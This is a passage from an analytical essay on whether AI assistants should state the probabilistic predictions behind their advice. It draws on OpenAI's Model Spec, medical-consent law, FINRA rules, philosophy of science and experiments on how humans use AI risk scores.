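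The same assumption affects financial advice. In the simulation by Choukhmane and colleagues, wages and job losses follow past US data, and the structured prompt included an instruction to assume normal employment risk for GPT-5.2. Young people can take the risk of holding a lot of stocks partly because their future wages are fairly safe. If AI makes those wages less certain, "keep 65% in stocks" becomes riskier advice for a 30-year-old, even if the forecast for stocks has not changed.

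## The case for stating the prediction, with the advice or in its place

A 30-year-old with insecure wages who reads "keep 65% in stocks" could adjust that advice more easily if the assistant stated what it assumes about wages. One view is that AI assistants should routinely give the prediction behind each recommendation. Another is that they should stop recommending, forecast the outcome of each option, and leave the choice to the user.

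### Honesty

If an assistant tells a user with stomach pain to "wait until morning", the user is relying on an unstated prediction that appendicitis is unlikely, and can't check it. If the assistant adds "the chance of appendicitis is about 1%, because you have no fever and the pain isn't getting worse", the user can correct a wrong detail or ask a nurse whether 1% sounds right.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, extends its rule against lying to deliberately withholding information that would "materially change the user's understanding of the truth". OpenAI also wants its models to account for the possible side effects of their advice, and to put the key points first if there are many.

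Whether an unstated prediction counts as such an omission depends on the words "deliberately" and "materially". A model that repeats the 4% withdrawal rule without estimating any returns has no forecast to withhold. A prediction is also not always material. A user would lose little by not hearing that a risk is far below the break-even probability, but would probably want to know that it is just under. An assumption the user would never guess, such as whatever leads GPT-5.2 to set high saving targets, is material too.

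A stricter version of the argument applies regardless of what the model considered. Under it, anyone who recommends an option vouches for whatever must be true for that option to be good. A model with no forecast would then have to make one or say that it is passing on a rule of thumb. That seems reasonable, since the model can say "this is a common rule, and I haven't estimated your returns" in one line.

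### Autonomy

The user usually knows more than the assistant about what is at stake. Suppose the chance of appendicitis is 4%. A user who lives near the hospital and has a break-even probability of 2% should go tonight, but a parent who lives two hours away and has a break-even probability of 9% should wait. Telling them "about 4%" helps both decide, even if the assistant doesn't know that the parent's children are asleep. To give each the right recommendation without the prediction, the assistant would have to ask about their circumstances and weigh them correctly. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no sign that ChatGPT Health does this, so users may have to make the adjustment themselves.

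The same applies to the engineer with the start-up offer, who knows her savings and her attitude to risk better than the assistant does. If the assistant puts the firm's chance of success at 15%, she should take the job if she is indifferent to risk, since her break-even probability is then 10%. She should refuse it if she has Bernoulli's preferences and modest savings, which raise the break-even probability to 33%.

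OpenAI has similarly written that its models should "empower users to make their own best decisions". But one probability is often not enough for that. The benefit of having surgery tonight depends on how likely the appendix is to burst by morning and what recovery would then involve. These are also medical predictions, and most users don't know them. For users to apply their own break-even point, the assistant therefore has to describe the outcomes as well as give their chances, and users can then decide how much each outcome would matter to them.

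On this view, the assistant still gives a recommendation, because many users won't want to work out the best choice themselves. It also states the prediction so that users with unusual circumstances can see when to depart from the advice.

### Accountability

A stated forecast can be compared with what happens. Suppose two AI advisors each tell 1,000 engineers to join start-ups, and the break-even probability is 10% for each engineer. One advisor thinks 15% of the firms will succeed and the other thinks 90% will. If 150 firms succeed, both gave good advice on average, and nobody could tell the advisors apart by their recommendations. If they had stated their forecasts, the second one's error would have been obvious. That error would harm the next group of engineers if their break-even probability was 33%, because the second advisor would tell them to join start-ups too.

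A vague forecast is almost as hard to prove wrong as an unstated one. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, who had worked on the estimate, asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Whether or not the attack came, the outcome could hardly have shown the estimate to be wrong.

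Scoring also requires someone to record the forecasts and find out what happened. A user who waits until morning and feels fine may never report it. AI companies are better placed than any human adviser to collect such records, because their models have many similar conversations, but disclosure alone doesn't oblige them to.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

The Model Spec has separate guidance on assumptions and on uncertainty. Both are "guidelines", the weakest kind of instruction in the document, so a user or developer can override them implicitly.

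OpenAI tells the model to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the nuisance of asking a question. If a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the model should answer for the city in New York and mention that there are other Rochesters. Most of the examples, like this one, concern what the user wants rather than what will happen, so an assistant could follow this guidance perfectly and never disclose a prediction.

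OpenAI's guidance on uncertainty comes closer. The model should express uncertainty whenever doing so "would (or should) influence the user's behavior", and be more explicit when it is less sure or the stakes are higher. OpenAI lists predictions of the future among the causes of uncertainty. A chance of appendicitis close to the break-even point clearly qualifies.

By default, the model should use phrases such as "I think" or "it might be", and should avoid percentages and confidence intervals unless the user or developer asks for them. For quantities it is unsure of, it may give round numbers or a range, such as 100 to 150 extinct species. Either rule could apply to the probability of an illness, depending on how the model words it. The default seems to permit "About one in a hundred people with these symptoms has appendicitis", which estimates a quantity in the world, but to discourage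 "I'm 99% sure that you don't have it", which puts a percentage on the model's own uncertainty. Both statements could come from the same evidence.

OpenAI also ranks answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. This ranking works for a question like the population of Paraguay, but not for a forecast of 70%, because no single outcome can show that forecast to be right or wrong.

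Two of the worked examples involve advice about the future. In one, a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him. The approved reply declines to predict and offers general insights into rebuilding trust, while the forbidden one assures him that she will. OpenAI does not consider a reply that gives an honest estimate. In the other, a user wants a resignation letter for tomorrow. The approved reply first points out that quitting without another income could significantly delay the user's plan to buy a home. This reply discloses a conditional forecast that the user did not request, but it does not indicate how likely the delay is.

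OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, organised around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty now includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that in unclear, sensitive or costly cases the model should state its assumption or ask, rather than decide silently. The example is an agent that pays bills automatically but checks with the user when the payee's bank details have changed.

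Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a new passage on paternalism, under which the model may raise overlooked consequences and help the user reflect, but must not treat its prediction of what the user might eventually decide as a decision already made. Quietly raising a client's saving target because clients tend to fall short would be hard to reconcile with this rule, since the client would have no chance to dispute the prediction.

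It is unclear whether the default against percentages survived. OpenAI retired most of its detailed style guidance and now wants style to follow what people prefer. Neither Newsroom America nor KIberblick mentions percentages or describes a duty to state the probability behind a recommendation. Constantin (2026) also notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow the document, so it describes an aim more than current behaviour.

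### The duties of human advisers

Doctors in the United Kingdom have a firmer duty. Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, gave birth in Lanarkshire in 1999. Diabetic mothers have a 9% to 10% risk that the baby's shoulders will get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not mention this, because serious harm to the baby was very unlikely and because she thought most women told of the risk would ask for a caesarean, which she thought was not in their interests. The baby's shoulders got stuck, and he was left with severe disabilities.

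The obstetrician had applied her own break-even threshold to a risk that only she knew about. The UK Supreme Court held in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) that this choice belonged to the patient. Doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about the material risks of a recommended treatment and about reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would.

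The judges added that materiality can't be reduced to percentages, since it depends on the stakes as well as the odds. They drew on an Australian case which shows that even a very small risk can be material. Maree Whitaker, who was nearly blind in one eye, agreed to surgery on it after asking anxiously about harm to the good one. Her surgeon did not mention a complication with odds of about 1 in 14,000. The complication blinded her good eye, and in 1992 the High Court of Australia held that he should have told her about the risk.

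*Montgomery* supports giving the prediction with the advice, not in place of it. The doctor still advises, must not overwhelm the patient with technical detail, and may leave out the risks if the patient would rather not know them.

FINRA, which oversees American brokers, has traditionally barred them from projecting investment performance to the public, but its Rule 2214 has long made an exception for interactive tools that show customers the likelihood of various investment outcomes. The firm must describe the tool's method, limitations and key assumptions, explain that results may vary with each use and over time, and disclose whether the tool favours certain investments and why. It must also include a fixed warning that the projections are hypothetical and are not guarantees. That warning would fit any projection, so the useful part is the list of key assumptions. For the advice "keep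 60% in stocks", the list would include the expected excess return and the volatility.

Neither duty applies to a general-purpose chatbot as such. *Montgomery* concerns what a doctor owes a patient, and no court appears to have extended it to a company whose chatbot discusses symptoms. Rule 2214 binds FINRA's member firms, and the main AI companies are not members. Both duties can apply when a professional uses the same model. A surgeon who takes a recommendation from a chatbot must still tell the patient about the material risks, and FINRA reminded its members in 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. So a person could ask the same model the same question in a broker's app and in a general chatbot, and only the broker would have to disclose the assumptions behind the answer.

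### Rudner and Jeffrey

The idea that an adviser should give only probabilities comes from a dispute about science. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to make value judgments in their role as scientists. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, Rudner thought we should demand much more certainty that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective.

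This is the break-even rule in another setting. For belt buckles, accepting a false hypothesis might be as bad as rejecting a true one, so the threshold for accepting it would be 50%. If passing a poisonous drug is 999 times as bad as throwing away a safe one, the threshold is 99.9%.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, and let other people decide what to do. One of his reasons was that the same hypothesis bears on many decisions with different stakes. A physician and a veterinarian may both need to know whether a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus, but the physician, who will give it to children, needs to be surer. Given a probability, each can decide whether it is high enough, whereas a simple declaration that the batch is safe will be too lax for the physician or too strict for the veterinarian.

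If an AI assistant knows the user's stakes, it faces one decision with one threshold, and Jeffrey's point about many decisions has little force. But it often knows very little about the user, as when people ask about their finances without giving a single dollar amount. An assistant that gives the same advice in response to thousands of such messages is in much the same position as the scientist with the vaccine.

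Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that to report that a hypothesis has a probability of 90%, a scientist must accept the claim that 90% is the right figure, and that takes another judgment about whether the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of belief is not the same as accepting a second hypothesis about that degree of belief. This seems right, but Rudner's worry still applies to gathering the evidence. A forecaster has to decide when to stop looking, and it makes sense to look longer when an error would do more harm. That decision involves the stakes even if the forecaster then reports exactly what it believes.

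The philosopher Katie Steele raised a related difficulty in 2012. Advisers often have to report on a scale coarser than their beliefs. The UN's climate panel, for example, uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66%. A scientist whose own probability lies near that boundary has to round it up or down, and the better choice depends on which error would do more harm. An assistant that must choose between "I think" and "it might be" faces the same problem. Jeffrey's solution therefore works best with numbers, which models should avoid by default under the 2025 Model Spec.

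### Forecasts where assistants now decline to give opinions

Scott Alexander applied this idea to AI in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026). He starts from the fact that companies have taught their assistants not to have opinions on controversial questions. He thinks this is mostly good, because nobody wants a chatbot that preaches. But he finds it disappointing that people are handing over more and more of their thinking to AI systems that must stay silent on the questions where good thinking matters most. If assistants do acquire opinions, they could easily be the opinions of the companies that make them, the governments that regulate them, or whoever complains most loudly.

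He suggests forecasting as a middle ground between opinion and fact. Developers could choose whichever method best predicts the answers to test questions, without anyone's politics affecting the choice. If a user asked how to vote, the assistant would describe what the world might look like under the US politicians JD Vance and Gavin Newsom, then discuss with the user which world is better, instead of naming a candidate. A forecast of a recession under one and a boom under the other might settle the matter. If a user asked whether to marry someone, the assistant would read whatever texts and emails the user shared and give a forecast instead of a yes or no, such as an 85% chance of divorce within five years.

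The user who had cheated got no prediction under the 2025 Model Spec. Alexander's proposal would give him a probability of being forgiven, and perhaps another for each way of seeking forgiveness. A reasonably accurate probability would be more useful to him than no prediction, but one the assistant made up would be worse.

Test scores justify trust only in questions like those in the test. Forecasting tournaments, in which the best AI systems now roughly match the best people, mostly ask about events such as elections and wars in the next year or so, and nobody has a large set of scored questions about individual marriages. Alexander doubts that the tournament results carry over to long-term or very unusual events. He asked two forecasting systems about a US–China treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres, which his political allies are working hard to bring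 about. They put the chance at 1% and 2.2%. He decided that the question was outside what the systems are good at, but conceded that this looked bad coming from someone who expects other people to be too stubborn to listen.

### Choosing the outcomes

An assistant that only forecasts still has to decide what to forecast. For the election, it could compare the two candidates on growth, deportations, abortion or the risk of war, and its selection could decide the user's vote even if every number were accurate. For the marriage, if it gives the chance of divorce within five years, it draws attention to one way things can go wrong and leaves out how happy the couple would be in the meantime and how the user would feel about staying single.

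Small details of a question also matter. To test one system, Alexander asked about a project to end the common cold. Forecasters need precise questions, so he asked whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040, and the system put the chance at 7%. It then offered to forecast a 25% cut by 2035. A donor might give up on the project after reading one forecast and support it after reading the other, and forecasting theory gives no reason to prefer either question.

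The second view therefore leaves some value judgments in advice, but makes them smaller and easier to see. If the assistant says only "vote for Newsom," the user can't tell which outcomes it considered or how much weight it gave them. A user who reads a forecast that covers only growth can notice that and ask about war. The assistant can also ask what the user cares about before forecasting. For outcomes that users don't think of, *Montgomery* provides a workable standard: the assistant should mention those that a reasonable person in the user's position would care about, and any that it knows this user cares about.

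Someone also has to choose which options to present. In 2023 the UK Supreme Court held in *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* that doctors may use professional judgment to decide which alternative treatments are reasonable, and need not discuss the others. An assistant that forecasts the results of "marry" and "don't marry" makes a similar choice if it leaves out "wait a year".

### Users who want a verdict

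Many people ask for advice because they want somebody to tell them what to do. A person with crushing chest pain needs to hear "call an ambulance", and a list of probabilities would only distract them. Even without an emergency, a forecast is of little use to someone who can't turn it into a decision. The user who lives near the hospital may be reassured by "There's a 4% chance of appendicitis", even though 4% is twice their break-even probability. Comparing two options on ten outcomes takes twenty forecasts, which few people could combine in their heads.

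Alexander is not entirely consistent about this. He proposes that AIs should describe the alternatives and let people choose, but he ends by hoping for advisors that tell us "what to do" and "what policies to vote for".

An assistant can often avoid choosing the user's values by making its recommendation depend on them. With a 4% chance of appendicitis, it could say, "Go tonight if the trip is easy. If it would be a serious burden, it's reasonable to wait, but go at once if the pain gets worse." This gives each of the two users a recommendation and shows why the advice differs. The approach works well when one or two facts about the user decide the matter, but less well for a marriage, where the user may have no clear idea of the stakes until they have talked them through.

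Giving the prediction with the advice works better for a user who simply wants an answer, since the assistant can give the recommendation in one sentence and the probability in the next. Giving the prediction in place of advice is more attractive for decisions about voting and marriage, where people disagree deeply about what is good and an assistant with many millions of users would have great influence if it took sides.

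### What a choice causes and what it reveals

A forecast can be accurate and still point to the wrong option. Alexander gives the example of Democrats choosing a presidential candidate. Suppose a forecaster gives Newsom a 50% chance of winning if nominated, and the socialist Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez a 90% chance if nominated. The party might conclude that it should nominate Ocasio-Cortez. But her chance may be higher because Democrats would nominate a socialist only in an economic crisis, when voters would blame the Republicans and elect almost any Democrat.

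The figures below are invented to fit his example, on the assumption that the party will choose one of the two and that the overall chance of a crisis is 20% whoever it chooses.

| | Newsom | Ocasio-Cortez |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning in a crisis | 97% | 95% |
| Chance of winning without a crisis | 47% | 45% |
| Chance of a crisis, given the news of this nomination | 6% | 90% |
| Chance of winning, given the news of this nomination | 50% | 90% |
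| Chance of winning if the party picks this candidate, with a 20% chance of a crisis | 57% | 55% |

Newsom is the stronger candidate with or without a crisis, but the forecast based on the news of the nomination puts him 40 points behind. That is an *evidential* conditional forecast. It answers the question "if I learned that the party had made this choice, what would I expect?" The last row gives *causal* conditional forecasts, which answer "what would happen if the party made this choice?" Both kinds average the chances of winning with and without a crisis. The evidential forecast weights them by how likely a crisis is given the choice, and the causal forecast by how likely a crisis is anyway:

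evidential forecast for Ocasio-Cortez = 0.90 × 95% + 0.10 × 45% = 90%

causal forecast for Ocasio-Cortez = 0.20 × 95% + 0.80 × 45% = 55%

Someone deciding what to do normally needs a prediction of what each option would cause. Couples who go to counselling tend to be in trouble already, so they probably separate more often than couples who don't. An assistant that had learned this pattern could tell a user that counselling makes separation more likely, when in fact it helps.

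The two forecasts are the same if the forecaster already knows everything that both influences the choice and affects the outcome. If an assistant already knows how bad things are between a couple, it learns nothing more about that from their decision to see a counsellor. So an assistant that asks good questions first is less likely to be misled, but it can't rule the problem out, because users have doubts and motives they don't mention.

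Users can also ask for the causal forecast. Alexander sees this as an advantage of AI forecasters over prediction markets, where bets on events have to be settled by what actually happens. A bet on "Ocasio-Cortez wins if nominated" can be settled only if the party nominates her, and by then there may well be a crisis. FutureSearch, the company behind one of the systems he tried, added an explicitly causal option after reading a draft of his essay.

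But, as he recognises, nobody can grade such a forecast with certainty afterwards. Suppose that half of a large group of couples are in serious trouble. Counselling would reduce their chance of separating from 65% to 50%, and the other couples' chance from 15% to 10%. An assistant that can't tell the two kinds of couple apart correctly forecasts a 30% chance of separation with counselling and 40% without. If 90% of the troubled couples and 10% of the others then go to counselling, 46% of those who went will separate, compared with 20% of those who didn't. These records would make an accurate assistant look badly wrong and counselling look harmful. Only a trial that sent couples to counselling at random would show the forecast rates of 30% and 40%. The accountability argument is therefore weakest for causal forecasts, which users need in order to choose.

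## The case for a bare recommendation and for selective disclosure

The arguments for stating a prediction depend on the assumption that users will read, understand and use it. Consumer law has relied on the same assumption for decades, with poor results. Some critics conclude that people need good advice more than information, which would favour an assistant that gives only a recommendation. A middle position is that an assistant should state a prediction only when doing so could change what the user does.

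### The record of mandated disclosure

The best-known critique is *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, by the American law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010). They found several hundred statutes in California, Michigan and Illinois that require one party to give another standard information before a decision, on matters from mortgages to dog breeding. They then surveyed the research on whether such laws work and concluded that they generally don't.

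A disclosure helps only if people find it, understand it and apply it, and many fail at each step. Some laws require hospitals to publish quality ratings, but fewer than 1% of patients in one survey knew the rating of their hospital or surgeon. A standard numeracy test has three questions: how many heads to expect in 1,000 coin tosses, what 1% of 1,000 is, and how to write 1 in 1,000 as a percentage. In a group of women with above-average literacy, 30% got every question wrong and only 16% got all three right. When researchers told women how much mammograms reduce the risk of dying from breast cancer, only 7% to 33% could apply the figures to their own risk. Many users would presumably have similar trouble with a disclosure such as "about a 1% chance of appendicitis".

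Disclosures also compete with each other for attention. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar (2014) describes a mortgage form that did well in laboratory tests after an American regulator carefully redesigned it. At a real closing, it is one of at least 50 forms that borrowers receive. He compares attention to a common pasture that each new disclosure law depletes a little more.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider limit their argument to pre-packaged information that a lawmaker has chosen. "About 1%, because you have no fever" is different because it answers a question the user has just asked, and the user can ask what it means. An assistant also controls the length of its whole reply, whereas no single agency can shorten the pile of mortgage forms. But if assistants had to state a prediction with every recommendation, they would soon overload users too. Someone who asked for advice twenty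 times a day would get twenty probabilities, mostly about trivial choices, and might learn to skip them all, including the one about the belly pain.

The two authors accept that very simple disclosures can work. Restaurants in Los Angeles, for example, must post a hygiene grade in the window. The grades seem to have influenced customers, and restaurants became cleaner. A grade leaves out nearly everything the inspector found, which may be why people use it.

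### Delegating the decision

Ben-Shahar and Schneider also argue that people facing a hard choice generally look for advice rather than data. Many people listen to an insurance agent's disclosures, let the agent choose, and skip the disclosures next time. Patients often want a doctor to propose a treatment, explain it, and ask for consent that is largely a formality. By the same reasoning, someone who asks an AI assistant to decide has delegated both the forecast and the decision, and would have asked for the forecast if they wanted it.

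This argument is convincing for the forecast, since the assistant probably knows more about appendicitis than the user does, but less so for the threshold, which depends on circumstances the assistant may not have asked about. *Montgomery* lets patients decline to hear about risks, but a user who asks "should I go to hospital?" has not clearly done so.

Delegation also requires an adviser who is expert and serves the client, and Ben-Shahar and Schneider acknowledge that neither is easy to ensure. An essay summarised on Private Law Theory accepts their evidence but points out that many disclosure laws responded to what firms did when they could write their own fine print. The same weaknesses in reading and reasoning that make disclosure fail also let firms exploit customers when there is no disclosure. If an AI company earned commission on brokerage accounts, a user who saw only "open an account"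 would have little chance of noticing a problem.

Another critic, writing in The Regulatory Review, replies that people do want disclosure, perhaps especially the kinds they never read, because it gives them an illusion of knowledge. But if a prediction such as "about 1%" only makes users feel informed, it may raise their confidence more than it improves their decisions.

### A number can claim too much

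A bare recommendation commits the assistant to less than a stated probability does. "Wait until morning" requires only that the chance of appendicitis is below about 2%. The assistant may have good reason to believe that without having any basis for choosing between 0.3% and 1.2%. If it says "0.8%", the user may reasonably assume that somebody measured it. An assistant that estimates probabilities badly can still give good advice, as long as its errors rarely put an estimate on the wrong side of the break-even point.

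A confident number can also discourage people from checking. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked people to judge whether statements were true, and gave them an AI's estimate of the probability and a link to a web search. People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI put the chance at 50%. Spending less time was reasonable in this study because the researchers had corrected the AI's estimates against known answers. Users who responded the same way to a number an assistant had made up would be checking less without good reason.

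These are mainly objections to precise numbers. An advisor can also disclose a rough estimate, such as "roughly one in a hundred, though it could be double that," which doesn't imply that anyone measured the probability.

### Why a coarser signal can help

In economics, *information design* is the study of what to tell a decision-maker. Someone who weighs evidence correctly can't do worse with the full probability than with a summary, because they could work out the summary themselves, but someone who weighs it badly may do better with the summary.

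*Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) models a person who has their own impression of a case and also receives a message based on an AI's score. *Coarsening* the score means dividing its range into bands and reporting only which band the score falls in. The designer announces the bands in advance, so the message is vague but honest. Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that if the person misjudges the evidence and the designer knows the person's impression, reporting only whether the score is above or below a well-chosen cutoff leads to better decisions than reporting the full score. Usually the designer doesn't know the person's impression. The best single cutoff is then roughly the break-even probability for someone who has only the AI's score. This holds if moving the cutoff slightly would barely change who follows the message, and if the people who follow it are fairly typical.

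Suppose a bank wants to approve any loan with a better than 50% chance of repayment. Half of the applications the AI favours score 60% and half score 90%, and these scores are accurate. Two loan officers know nothing that the AI doesn't, but each averages the AI's figure with their own estimate. The message "above 50%" is equivalent to a figure of 75%, because the two scores are equally likely.

| Officer's own estimate | Sees a score of 60% | Sees a score of 90% | Sees only "above 50%" |
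|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45%, refuses | 60%, approves | 52.5%, approves |
| 20% | 40%, refuses | 55%, approves | 47.5%, refuses |

With the full score, both officers refuse the 60% applicants and approve the 90% applicants, so they are right 65% of the time on average. With only the message, the officer who starts at 30% approves everyone and is right 75% of the time, while the officer who starts at 20% refuses everyone and is right 25% of the time. Coarsening helps mildly stubborn people and hurts very stubborn ones, so its overall effect depends on how many people are in each group.

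Dreyfuss and Hoong tested this on 149 American loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. Each judged 50 simplified versions of real applications, ten under each of five conditions, and earned ten cents for every correct decision. Wrong approvals and wrong refusals cost the same, so the break-even probability was 50%.

| What the specialist saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
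|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| The AI's full score | 70% |
| Whether the score was above 30% | 69% |
| Whether the score was above 50% | 74% |
| Whether the score was above 70% | 67% |

Approving everyone would have been right 66% of the time, and following the AI 82%. Like the officers in the example, specialists who saw the full score gave too much weight to their own impressions. Specialists also worked about 7% faster with the 50% message than with the full score. When they could choose their form of help, only 69 of the 149 chose the full score.

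This is good evidence that less information can produce better decisions, but it doesn't transfer easily to personal advice. The AI had all the information that the specialists had, so they would have done best to follow it every time. Users of an AI assistant usually know a lot about their own lives that it doesn't. The message also helped only when the cutoff was right. At 30% or 70%, the specialists did no better than with no AI. An assistant that says "wait until morning" has also applied a cutoff, which will be wrong if it has misjudged the user's stakes. Unlike the loan specialists, the user may not know what that cutoff is.

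### Evidence for the full number

Agarwal and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in their fact-checking experiment. In its first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's estimate. Their accuracy was about 73% when the estimate was 24%, about 79% when it was 81%, and only 62% when it was 50%. The curve of accuracy against the estimate is *convex*, meaning it sags in the middle.

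When the curve has this shape, merging different estimates can't improve accuracy. If the AI took equal numbers of statements at 24% and 81% and called them all "about 50%", average accuracy on them would fall from 76% to little more than 62%. The researchers therefore predicted that showing people the full number would be best.

In a second stage, new participants were right 68.9% of the time with no estimate, 72.3% with the full number, and 72.5% with a "stoplight" version that rounded every estimate to 24%, 57% or 81%. Rounding made no clear difference because accuracy changes fairly steadily within each of the three bands. So an assistant could probably say "unlikely", "uncertain" or "likely" and lose very little, as long as users understood the words as intended.

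The fact-checkers in one experiment could look things up and added useful knowledge to the AI's estimate, while the loan specialists in the other added none. Agarwal and colleagues also worked out that if the aim is instead to get people to follow the AI whether or not it is right, the best signal is a simple yes or no. A company that judged its assistant by how often users took its advice would therefore favor bare recommendations even if they didn't improve users' decisions.

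Letting the AI make some of the decisions alone worked better still. The best policy had the AI decide when its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, and had people judge the other statements with the estimate shown. This was right 74.9% of the time. Hiding the estimate from people gave 74.7%, so showing it made no detectable difference. The researchers also estimated that if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o, the model they had used, the best combination of people and AI would barely beat the AI alone.

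For questions of fact, then, the case for delegation gets stronger as models improve. But the right recommendation, unlike the truth of a statement about history, depends on who is asking. "Take the job" can be right for one engineer and wrong for another with the same offer.

### Advice that overrides what the user knows

A bare recommendation can also make people ignore things that only they know. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model a person who finds a mistake worse if they made it against advice, which they call *recommendation dependence*. For example, a judge who releases a defendant against an algorithm's recommendation will face more criticism if the defendant commits a crime. Even with no one watching, people may compare the result with what would have happened if they had followed the advice. The mathematical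 model shows what would follow if people felt this way, but the paper doesn't measure how many do.

We can apply the model to the user who lives near the hospital. A needless night there costs this user 1 unit, and going brings 50 units of benefit if the cause is appendicitis, so the break-even probability is about 2%. The assistant says "wait until morning". After this advice, the user would feel foolish about a needless trip, which adds 4 units to its cost and raises the break-even probability to about 9%. Suppose the pain has moved to the lower right side, which the user didn't mention, and even after allowing for the advice, the user thinks there is a 5% chance of appendicitis. That is above the original 2%, so the user has good reason to go, but stays at home because it is below 9%.

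McLaughlin and Spiess prove that this effect can make any recommendation worse than none. The evidence on how people behave is mixed. The loan specialists and the fact-checkers both followed the AI too little. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), which studies college advising, cites research by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people relied on algorithms too much when their own insight was more valuable and too little when it was less valuable. If that pattern is common, bare advice will do the most harm to users who know something important.

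Stating the probability may not solve this. A user who hears "0.5%" will probably take it to mean "wait", and may feel just as foolish about going. In the model, the distortion remains when the person sees the full risk score. McLaughlin and Spiess propose withholding the score when it is close to the break-even point, so that the person has no advice to defy. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) similarly includes the option of making no recommendation, which forces the person to make an active decision.

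### Selective disclosure

The middle position tries to keep replies short without hiding predictions that matter. Under this rule, an assistant gives its advice and mentions the prediction behind it only in these cases:

- the plausible range of the prediction crosses the break-even point
- the user probably believes something different
- the user asks.

The engineer with the start-up offer would give up 60,000 in pay for shares that will be worth 600,000 if the firm succeeds. If she is indifferent to risk, her break-even probability is 10%. Suppose the assistant estimates the firm's chance of success at 8%, with a plausible range of 4% to 20%. At 8% she would lose 12,000 on average by moving, so the assistant leans towards staying. At 20% she would gain 60,000 on average, so the advice could easily be wrong. The assistant should say something like "This is close. I'd put the firm's chance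 at about 8%, but it could be anywhere from 4% to 20%, and the move pays off above 10%." She may know something that settles the matter, such as that the firm has just signed its first large customer.

Now suppose the estimate is 45%, with a range of 30% to 60%. Across that range, she would gain between 120,000 and 300,000 on average by moving. The advice is the same throughout, so the advisor only needs to tell her to take the job.

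Her own beliefs could still be a reason to state the 45%. If she thinks success is almost certain, she might take the job and take out a mortgage that she can afford only if the shares pay off. If she thinks the firm is doomed, she will ignore the advice unless the assistant explains why it rates the firm's chances higher.

OpenAI's 2025 guidance, that a model should express uncertainty when it would influence the user's behaviour, is similar but leaves out the comparison with a break-even point. The best policy in the fact-checking experiment is closer, since it showed people the number only when the AI was unsure. But it is weak support because the AI made the other decisions itself and showing the number added almost nothing.

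McLaughlin and Spiess disagree with this recommendation less than they seem to, even though they would keep quiet near the break-even point. In the versions of their model that they work through, a score exactly at the break-even point doesn't push the person either way. An assistant that says "this is close", gives the range and leaves the choice open is nearly as neutral. A firm "stay where you are" with "8%" attached would be much worse, because the engineer would have advice to defy and a number that seems to justify defying it.

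### Where the rule can fail

The assistant has to know the break-even point, which is often as uncertain as the prediction. The engineer's break-even point rises to 33% if she has Bernoulli's preferences and modest savings, which puts it inside the range of 30% to 60%. An assistant that doesn't know her savings should therefore state the 45% prediction or ask about her savings first. In general, an assistant has to disclose more when it knows less about the user.

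Whether the range crosses the break-even point is also a crude test. If the range were 9.5% to 10.5%, the advice could flip, but a wrong choice would cost her at most 3,000 on average. With the range of 4% to 20%, wrongly staying could cost her 60,000. A better rule would be based on how much the user could lose by following the advice if the estimate is wrong.

A more serious difficulty is that the model has to estimate its own range. An overconfident model will give ranges that are too narrow, and so will give no warning when the user most needs one. In the psychiatric triage study described earlier, chatbots expressed high confidence in all 23 of the emergencies they missed. If their ranges had been just as overconfident, the rule would have produced no warning in any of those cases. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this problem by setting their limits of 33% and 69% from about 45,000 judgements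 of statements with known answers. No comparable record exists for individual job offers.

Checking one prediction at a time can miss a combination that matters. Suppose the engineer's shares might be worth only 150,000 if the firm succeeds, instead of 600,000, and the chance of success might be 30% instead of 45%. The lower value alone would make the shares worth 67,500 on average, and the lower chance alone would make them worth 180,000. Both amounts are more than the 60,000 she gives up, so neither change alone would alter the advice. Together, they would make the shares worth only 45,000 on average, and the move would be a mistake.

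The rule also misses any assumption that the model doesn't identify as a prediction. An assistant that advises retraining as an accountant might check the range for exam pass rates but not whether the occupation will last. That omission could easily matter more than anything it discloses. Routine disclosure has the same problem, but a user who always sees the main prediction is more likely to notice that an important one is missing.

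Selective disclosure also weakens accountability. The advisor that expected 90% of start-ups to succeed, when only 15% did, would have had a range far above 10%. Under this rule it would never have stated the forecast, so nobody could have scored it. Developers could fix this by recording every prediction and showing users only some.

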